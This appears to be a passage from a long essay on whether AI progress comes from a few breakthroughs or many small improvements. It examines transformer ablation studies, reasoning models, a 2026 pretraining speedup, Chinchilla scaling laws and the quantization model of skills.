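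Efficiency gains multiply if they don't overlap. A fivefold gain followed by a twofold gain lets developers reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and estimated that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. A single advance could produce that figure, but so could 50 improvements of 22% each. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which it was.

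### Taking a transformer apart

Before 2017 the leading network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes one word at a time and updates a running summary after each one. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. It can draw directly on every earlier word when processing each word, and in training it can process all the words of a passage at once. Developers have since replaced many of the transformer's parts.

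Gundlach and colleagues built a small modern transformer and reversed these later changes one at a time, a procedure known as ablation. Each time, they measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. They tested five kinds of part:

- Activation functions are the simple formulas that a network applies to the numbers passing between its layers.
- Positional encodings give the network information about the order of the words.
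- Normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network so that they don't grow or shrink out of control.
- Learning-rate schedules set how large the adjustments are at each stage of training.
- Optimisers are the rules that turn errors into adjustments.

Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold. Normalisation and the choice of optimiser helped most, while the common learning-rate schedules hardly differed. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them all together, including the gain from switching from an LSTM, predicted that the modern network would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the actual figure was 7.9. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers is therefore likely to overestimate the total.

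Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for three things they had not tested: better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and "mixture-of-experts" designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. This brought the total to about 76-fold, still nearly 300 times smaller than Ho's estimate.

Most of the missing gain appeared when they compared networks of different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million adjustable values. Loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, and the transformer's curve was steeper than the LSTM's. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as efficient at 4.4. They put the gain at about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for 2023, and estimated that replacing LSTMs with even an early transformer gave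 a 352-fold gain. Later changes to the transformer did not make its curve noticeably steeper, so their benefit stayed about the same at every size.

Another change mattered more at larger scales. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger network on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a recipe that put most of any extra compute into network size. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that network size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla that way. The earlier recipe was wrong partly because it relied on tests of small networks, where the two recipes do about equally well. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction had improved compute efficiency 3.7-fold by 2023, assuming that developers followed the first recipe and then switched to the second.

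Logarithms are a fair way to divide the credit, because gains multiply and so their logarithms add. A tenfold gain adds 1 to the base-10 logarithm whether it comes early or late.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Logarithm | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Rebalancing size and text | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
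| Together | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two changes make up (2.55 + 0.57)/3.53, or 88%, of the total. Ho's estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times larger than the reconstruction, but if small improvements accounted for that entire gap, the transformer's share would fall only from 72% to 59%. The gap may not be real, since another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that correcting a bias in the historical data could lower Ho's estimate by about a factor of ten.

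### Why both sides can claim the transformer

Hanson told AI Impacts that he would have to reconsider if a better architecture improved performance by a factor of 10 or 100. The transformer meets that standard when the improvement is measured in compute. It is also a general method, since developers use it for text, pictures and much else, and it is the best example so far of a breakthrough algorithm in AI.

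Hanson could reply that saving compute is not the same as improving performance. In these experiments, the part of the transformer's loss that training can remove fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.093. A 352-fold gain in compute therefore reduces that part of the loss by a factor of only about 1.7 (352^0.093 ≈ 1.7). The size of the advance depends on whether one measures the compute needed to reach a given loss or the loss reached with a given amount of compute, and neither measure shows how useful the resulting system is.

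The advantage also arrived gradually. At the smallest scale in the study, the transformer and all the later changes together gave less than an eightfold gain. Notable models used about 4.1 times as much compute each year, so the gain from the same invention grew every year. Even the 77-fold gain of 2017 was not extraordinary by AI Impacts' method, which requires a large jump to equal 100 years of earlier progress. The gain equals just under five years of progress at the average rate Ho estimated, or about 21 years at the much slower rate of everything in the table except the transformer. The method calls for the rate before 2017, which neither of these is, but both results are well below 100 years.

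This makes steady progress weak evidence that many small inventions are responsible. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers of unchanged design. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. A chart that uses the LSTM as its baseline would therefore show rapid, steady "algorithmic progress", although nobody had invented anything in that period.

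People may also fail to recognise a breakthrough, because a method could do worse than its rivals in small tests and better in large ones, which only a few companies can afford. This is some encouragement to people who believe in a great undiscovered algorithm, but it also suggests that finding one would take large tests as well as a clever idea.

### How secure the estimate is

The 352-fold figure comes from a very long extrapolation. The fitted curves start at 10¹⁶ operations, and the figure applies to about a million times as many, so a small error in the steepness of either curve would change the figure greatly.

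The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each type of network and used a single-layer LSTM, which did better than two layers in their tests. But researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on doing the same for LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

Tuning has already changed the result of one such comparison, between two optimisers. Stochastic gradient descent, a basic optimiser, uses one step size for all of a network's values, while Adam, a popular one, adapts the step for each value. Researchers long thought the basic method was inherently worse for transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Srećković and others found only a very small difference once the settings were right. Adam still has a practical advantage because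 it works without perfect settings, which saves a great deal of effort. Gundlach's group found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with the basic method when they fed it more than 128 examples at a time.

The largest omission is data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better models gave a 3.7-fold gain. The 2019 collection had about nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The later collections drew on the whole internet, and some used a program trained to pick out text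 that improves a model.

This favours the many-tools view, because collecting, extracting and filtering text is mostly the kind of detailed work that Hanson thinks is missing from architecture diagrams. But the comparison covers only the period after the transformer's invention, so it doesn't show how data ranks against the transformer itself. Patel and Han also suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good.

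They add that measuring efficiency undervalues much of the work on models. Larger training runs tend to break down because the adjustments to the model become far too large or shrink to almost nothing, or because the computers run out of memory. Many improvements did little for a small model but made much larger ones possible. Hanson says a big idea needs complementary ideas, and these improvements are examples. The transformer could deliver a gain of several hundredfold only because other people had solved hundreds of problems with chips, memory and unstable training.

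### Eighty-two steps in the NanoGPT speedrun

Small improvements can add up to a large speedup even when the basic architecture stays the same. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that, starting in May 2024, 82 recorded steps cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup. If all the steps had been equal, each would have made training about 4% faster.

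The early records generally brought larger gains than the later ones, and the third introduced a new optimiser, Muon, which was a major advance. But new ideas about architecture were still appearing at record 58, so the later gains did not come only from refining one early discovery. An April 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes* classified the contributions that people and AI agents made to the contest. Any such classification covers only successes, since failed ideas never become records.

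METR interviewed two leading contributors and also had an AI model estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. METR then let six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, though stronger models have since appeared.

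A 33-fold gain without replacing the transformer is larger than Gundlach's ablations would suggest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an even larger figure. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of this gain came from abandoning LSTMs.

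The two results differ partly because they measure different things. The speedrun is scored in minutes, so contestants can also win by making better use of the chips, and they can tune everything for one small model and one target. Gundlach and colleagues counted operations and tested a limited list of standard changes. Still, the 700-fold figure is a good reason not to treat the 88% as a general law about AI progress. Many modest improvements can add up to a gain as large as the transformer's, at least for small models.

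### Reasoning models and a faster trend

Developers train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text. In the second stage, which often uses reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. In 2024 developers began to use much more reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

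Progress sped up at around the same time. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examined four measures of ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale; an index of mathematical ability; and METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit each of the three best. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

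Epoch AI's index scores show the size of the jump. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 132.3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, about 6.5 points in 14 months. By December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had reached 142.3, another ten points in about seven months. But Epoch AI's best estimate of when the trend changed was April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. With so few top models, a statistical fit can't date the change precisely.

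The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It is a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions. The measure also had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The exception may still be important, because the three measures that showed acceleration mostly test mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. A method that improved performance only in these subjects would be a powerful but narrow tool, and nobody has yet shown how far the speedup extends beyond them.

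A comparison of OpenAI's models helps to separate the two stages of training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives figures for each model's pretraining loss and its score on a version of the Epoch index that the AI company Anthropic uses internally:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 (reasoning) | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
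| o3 (reasoning) | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and the two reasoning models predicted text almost equally well, so the gain of 15 to 22 points must have come mainly from changes made after pretraining. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three but scored below both reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though the models also cost much more to run.

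Reasoning training is the strongest candidate for a second breakthrough algorithm after the transformer. The main doubt is whether it counts as a single method. Epoch AI points out that developers did more reinforcement learning, had models write out their reasoning and used more compute on each answer within the same few months. No public experiment has separated the effects of these changes the way Gundlach and colleagues did for the parts of a transformer.

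### The pretraining acceleration of 2026

Pretraining seemed to have slowed down. Then, on 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its own pretraining record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The post gives each model's loss on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which the models had not seen in training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another.

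Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the results for METR. Loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate reduce the loss by about 0.12, as much as five years at the old rate. That is a striking change, but less than the ten years of progress that AI Impacts required to count a jump.

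METR's estimates of the ratio also range from four to ten times, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The old rate was also unusually low, which makes almost any improvement look fast by comparison. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later.

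The blog post also mentions two doubts about the measurements. OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens during the period, which can affect the loss per token, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the bend was an artefact. Microsoft later tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample, with the same tokens, and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This makes a pure artefact less likely, and it means that OpenAI was not the only company to get well below GPT-4's loss.

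Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what caused the acceleration. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. That explanation leaves out how many advances there were and how much each contributed.

Much of the bend could be steady progress that built up out of sight and appeared all at once when OpenAI could finally train larger models. In *gw's Shortform*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gw points out that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also struggled to scale up pretraining during those two years. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* supports the second point, reporting that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5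 because OpenAI was short of chips and had found ways to improve its models with less compute.

Other companies' records don't show the same sharp bend. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, perhaps because the loss had kept falling in earlier years. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. METR also found no bend in early 2026 in either the Epoch index or its own index of capabilities. Some METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, an ability that raises benchmark scores without lowering the loss.

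Anthropic's models did start improving faster, but earlier, around October 2025. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR studied the company's internal data for 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) METR concluded that extra computing power was not the cause. A big breakthrough might have started the speedup but could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speedup came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

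If that is correct, Anthropic's progress became faster but no more dependent on large single improvements. A laboratory whose AI agents find and test small improvements twice as fast will advance twice as fast, even without any large ones. However, Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public report, so outsiders cannot check it. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that each extra point on the Epoch index made AI research about 9% more productive. The gain would need to be 15% per point for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers. They also found signs that the gain was rising.

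nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of forum posts, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's own doubling came in late 2025. Both companies may have had the same speedup from reasoning training, with Anthropic getting it later. In that case, one broad method accounts for both changes, which suits the general-theory view much better than METR's explanation does.

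It is also unclear whether Anthropic's record shows one jump or a lasting change of pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the company's released models could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. A lasting increase in pace looks more likely once its unreleased models are included.

Hanson wrote in 2018 that two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence against him than one. The faster fall in OpenAI's loss may be the sum of many small advances that the company had been saving up, so it is not yet good evidence of a second lump. Reasoning training is a better candidate because it raised scores abruptly, several companies adopted it, and it came only seven years after the transformer. Hanson set no threshold, so he could still reject it as too small or too limited to mathematics and programming. OpenAI could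 settle the matter for the 2026 models by removing the new methods one at a time, as Gundlach and colleagues did. A tenfold gain from one method would count as a second lump, while twenty-five improvements of 10% each would give about the same total and fit Hanson's prediction.

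## Whether scaling laws are general laws of intelligence

Gundlach and colleagues could extend their comparison of transformers and LSTMs over a millionfold range of compute only because loss falls regularly as training is scaled up. A scaling law is a formula that describes this fall. Scaling laws are the closest thing AI has to an established quantitative law, so they are the obvious candidate for a general law of intelligence.

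### The formula and a worked prediction

The best-known version comes from the DeepMind researchers who trained Chinchilla. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted it to more than 400 language models:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network.
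- D is the number of tokens of text in training.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the network's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.

The formula doesn't supply E, A, B, α and β. Researchers have to estimate them from training runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, put them at E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, and 70 billion to the power 0.3478 is about 5,915, so its size term is 482.01/5,915, or 0.081. The same calculation gives the other terms, and also those for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used about as much compute:

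| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor, E | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Size term | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

A model with a loss of 1.97 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.2 equally likely tokens (e^1.97 ≈ 7.2). The formula predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla than for Gopher, although Chinchilla is a quarter of the size, and Chinchilla did perform better. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. The models used to fit the formula had at most about 16 billion parameters, so the prediction was an extrapolation to larger models.

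The formula also shows how quickly returns diminish. Halving the size term takes about 7.3 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 6.7 times as much text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so halving the loss above the floor takes about 49 times as much compute.

### How the law has been corrected

For ten times as much compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 a network 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended multiplying both by about 3.2. Hoffmann's group attributed part of the difference to the learning rate, which developers lower gradually during training. Kaplan's group had measured some losses partway through long runs, before the rate had come down, and these losses were higher than shorter runs would have given with the rate fully lowered. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that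 found other causes, including that Kaplan's group didn't count the parameters that represent the vocabulary.

The 2022 paper also contained a mistake. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the program that fitted the formula had stopped too early. The resulting constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20 and the paper's two other methods also gave about 20. The paper's error margins were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.92 with the original constants and 1.97 with the corrected ones. That difference is about twice the predicted gap between Chinchilla and Gopher in the table.

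Even the corrected ratio of 20 is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers often train small models on far more text than that ratio implies, because small models are cheaper to run.

### Where the constants change

The constants of a scaling law depend on the training text, unlike the speed of light, which is the same whatever the light source. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to C4, a public collection of web pages, and found a floor of about 1.87 and a value of 0.353 for both exponents, though the fit used only 54 data points and forced the exponents to be equal. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work suggesting that better text lowers the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

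A new architecture can change the slope of a scaling law, as the move from LSTMs to transformers did, but it doesn't always. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that refine a whole passage in stages instead of writing it token by token. The optimal model size and amount of training text grew with compute at about the same rates as in ordinary language models, but for a given amount of compute, the diffusion models needed 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as under the Chinchilla rule. The form of a scaling law therefore transfers to new architectures better than its specific numbers do.

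Reinforcement learning has its own curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), mostly on training models to solve mathematics problems. The share of problems solved rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{b}}$$

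R₀ is the score at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and b sets how steeply the score rises. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and closely predicted the next 50,000. But the ceiling depended on the method. Calculating the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Hanson thinks unglamorous details like this get too little credit.

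A good fit does not show which curve is right. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared this S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted almost perfectly. In mathematics, their predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute already used, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. The two curves diverge in the long run, since the S-shaped curve levels off and the straight line would eventually pass 100%.

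The other evidence on reinforcement learning is also mixed. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage shrank, and at first the 32-billion model did better than the 72-billion one for the same compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best network size for game-playing agents follows a power law. Its predictions guided the training of an agent that set a record of 54% on Craftax, a difficult game benchmark. Power laws therefore apply beyond text, but nobody has one set of constants that covers both text and games.

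### What loss tells us about abilities

A law of intelligence should help predict what a system can do. Loss is an average over millions of tokens, and two models with the same average could be good at different things.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported a regular link between loss and performance. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to interpret. In one comparison, which of two training datasets seemed better for answering questions about a conversation depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web pages or on computer code.

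Some of this irregularity comes from the experiments. For example, one reading test showed no trend in one set of models but a clearer trend in another set that covered a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may make predictions more reliable, just as training neural networks was once notoriously difficult and is now routine.

The link between loss and ability is much tighter under controlled conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data to equal loss have about equal abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or the way they split text into tokens. This fits the view that loss measures something general. But the finding applies to pretraining, and later training can change a model's abilities a great deal.

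The average loss also leaves out useful information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's future scores from its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, it did 44% better than the usual formulas, which use only the average loss. The paper also notes that scores averaged over many tasks follow smooth curves even though scores on single tasks may improve, stall or decline. A smooth average is therefore poor evidence that the individual tasks follow similar curves.

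### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how a smooth curve could arise from many separate skills. They call each skill or piece of knowledge a quantum, after Max Planck's idea that energy comes in indivisible packets. Their argument has four steps:

1. Predicting text requires many separate pieces, such as a fact, a rule of grammar or a method of adding numbers. A model has either learned a piece or not.
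2. Some pieces help far more often than others. If we rank them by how often they help, the frequencies follow a power law.
3. Training reduces loss fastest by learning the commonest pieces first, so a model that knows n pieces knows the top n.
4. A larger model has room for more pieces, and more text contains enough examples of rarer ones. Scaling up therefore moves a model further down the list.

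Suppose the k-th piece helps in proportion to 1/k², and each piece reduces the loss by the same amount whenever it helps. The second piece then helps a quarter as often as the first, and the tenth a hundredth as often. The loss that remains after n pieces is proportional to what is left of the sum:

$$\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k^2} \approx \int_n^{\infty} \frac{dk}{k^2} = \frac{1}{n}$$

Doubling the number of pieces therefore roughly halves the remaining loss:

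| Pieces learned | Share of the removable loss that remains |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% |
| 20 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 0.60% |
| 200 | 0.30% |

These figures would plot as a simple law with one exponent, even though the model contains only a list of unrelated tricks. A simple law for total performance is therefore compatible with the many-tools view. The law would be general, but it would describe how the tools are distributed rather than a principle they share.

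The model can say more than that. If the k-th piece helps in proportion to 1/k^(1+α), the remaining loss is proportional to 1/n^α. If every piece also takes up the same number of parameters, α is the exponent for network size in the scaling law. So an estimate of α gives an estimate of how unequal the pieces are, and there are several to choose from:

| α | Where it comes from | Removable loss covered by the ten commonest pieces | Pieces needed to cover 90% |
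|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The example above | 94% | 6 |
| 0.348 | Besiroglu and colleagues, loss above the floor | 64% | about 430 |
| 0.24 | Michaud and colleagues, counting skills in a small model | 50% | about 8,400 |
| 0.083 | Michaud and colleagues, the whole loss | 22% | about 600 billion |

The top row resembles the "mother lode" of about ten big pieces. The third row is much closer to Hanson's toolbox, though ten tools still provide half of the benefit. The last figure is too large to take literally, which suggests that part of the loss is a floor that learning can't remove. Most of the disagreement between the rows therefore comes from uncertainty about the floor and how to identify a piece. Even if the quantization model is correct, we can't yet use scaling laws to determine how lumpy intelligence is.

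### Evidence for separate pieces

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. For each subtask, the network received a string of 100 binary digits and had to determine whether three particular digits added up to an odd or an even number. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law, so some came up much more often than others. The networks learned each subtask quite suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, but their average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but only in a problem the researchers had built from separate pieces.

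The pattern is less clear in real language. In a family of models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on many pieces at once, just as height depends on many genes. They also grouped 10,000 of the smallest model's correct predictions by which parameters each one depended on. Many groups made sense as skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The 0.24 in the table comes from the sizes of these groups, but its uncertainty is at least 0.2, so this is a very rough check.

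Larger experiments have since given the idea more support. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed individual tokens through more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Loss on a typical token stayed high, fell over a short stretch of training and then levelled off. The drops came at much the same time in runs with different random starting values, so they were not just the noise that Michaud and colleagues had feared. Loss dropped early for many tokens and later for progressively fewer, and this distribution of times was enough to reconstruct the smooth overall curve. Loss fell 11% faster when Wang and colleagues gave more weight to text that the model was about to become able to learn.

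The experiment shows that learning is more uneven than the average suggests, but not that each drop on a token reflects a separate skill. A single general improvement could make thousands of tokens predictable at different times, because some are harder than others.

Critics have also questioned whether the pieces are independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization model mostly ignores how skills build on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn the components of a task before the task itself. If one early skill makes a hundred later ones easier, it is much more valuable than its own frequency suggests. The same difficulty arises with tools that make other tools. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the effect of network size well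 but usually underestimates the benefit of longer training. An alternative model, in which skills are learned one after another like falling dominoes, seems to match published results better on this point. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes that networks learn many pieces gradually and in parallel.

The power law may arise without a list of unequal skills. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained neural networks on random walks, which are sequences made by moving at random from point to point in a graph. These data contain no obvious power law, yet the loss still followed one. So a smooth curve doesn't show whether intelligence consists of many separate skills or follows from a single principle.

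### Predicting the exponent from language

A deeper theory would explain why the exponents have the values they do. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) explain the exponent for the amount of text using two properties of the text.

The first property is how fast the connection between two tokens fades as they get further apart. Cagnetta and colleagues found that its strength at a distance of n tokens is proportional to n^(−β). (This β is not the one in the Chinchilla formula.) In a sample of P tokens, random noise is proportional to 1/√P, so a model can detect the connection only up to the distance where its strength falls to the level of the noise. That distance is proportional to P^(1/(2β)). If β were 1, for example, four times as much text would double the distance.

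The second property is how much earlier text helps. When a reader can use the previous n tokens, the remaining uncertainty about the next one, above the floor, is proportional to n^(−γ). Putting the two together gives:

$$L(P) - L_\infty \propto \left(P^{1/(2\beta)}\right)^{-\gamma} = P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

More training text lets a model use more of the preceding context, which makes the next token easier to predict. A formula based on this effect has no constants to adjust afterwards, and it closely matched the learning curves of two kinds of transformer on a collection of simple stories and a collection of Wikipedia articles.

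These are small collections, and the theory applies only when the amount of text, rather than network size or compute, limits performance. Cagnetta and colleagues had to use trained language models to estimate γ, because it is impossible to count every possible context. The theory assumes that a network quickly learns whatever is within its reach, and they expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks. Still, this is much stronger evidence than a curve fitted after the results were known.

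If the exponent depends on how correlations between words weaken with distance in English prose, the scaling law seems to describe language as much as intelligence. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It uses a chain of explicit assumptions to derive neural scaling from Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The derivation doesn't explain why language has these statistics.

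### The case for a theory of deep learning

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a mathematical theory of it, which the paper calls "learning mechanics", is already taking shape. The theory would predict averages and totals, as the theory of gases predicts pressure without following each molecule. The paper bases its case on simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, the behavior of networks as they become infinitely large, simple laws found by experiment, rules for choosing training settings, and signs that different networks learn similar internal representations.

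One of the laws concerns the size of the steps in training. If the loss is a valley with curvature s, then at a distance x from the bottom it is sx²/2, and a training step with learning rate η moves the network from x to (1 − ηs)x. When s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last, and training should diverge. In experiments with three architectures, the curvature rose to about 2/η and then stayed close to it. Theorists have since partly explained why. When the network starts to swing from side to side, the swings push it towards areas where the curvature is lower. This law is precise and holds across different networks, though the experiments used small images and a simpler training method than developers use for language models.

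Simon and colleagues acknowledge that developers still find most of their methods by trial and error, and that no theory can reliably predict scaling exponents in realistic settings. Sceptics point out that researchers have been looking for such a theory for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks are recent, that experiments on them are unusually cheap and exact, and that most sciences took decades to mature. In April 2026 they also doubted that AI working alone would produce the theory before people did. That doubt looks less justified now that OpenAI's models have since settled the exponent of matrix multiplication.

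A more serious doubt is that the theory may not cover the part of intelligence that Hanson cares about. Simon and colleagues compare their project to physics, and the study of the particular mechanisms inside a trained network to biology. They concede that meaningful skills are hard to describe mathematically. For example, nobody can write down a formula for telling dogs from cats in a photograph, which is why people train networks to do it. Learning mechanics could therefore fully succeed in giving us a short theory of how networks learn, while a description of what they learn could still be as long and untidy as Hanson expects.

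## General and specialised AI systems compared, from 1957 to 2026

Since the 1950s, AI researchers have disagreed about whether to work on one general method or on the details of particular tasks. They have built working programs of both kinds, so both approaches have a long record of results.

### The General Problem Solver

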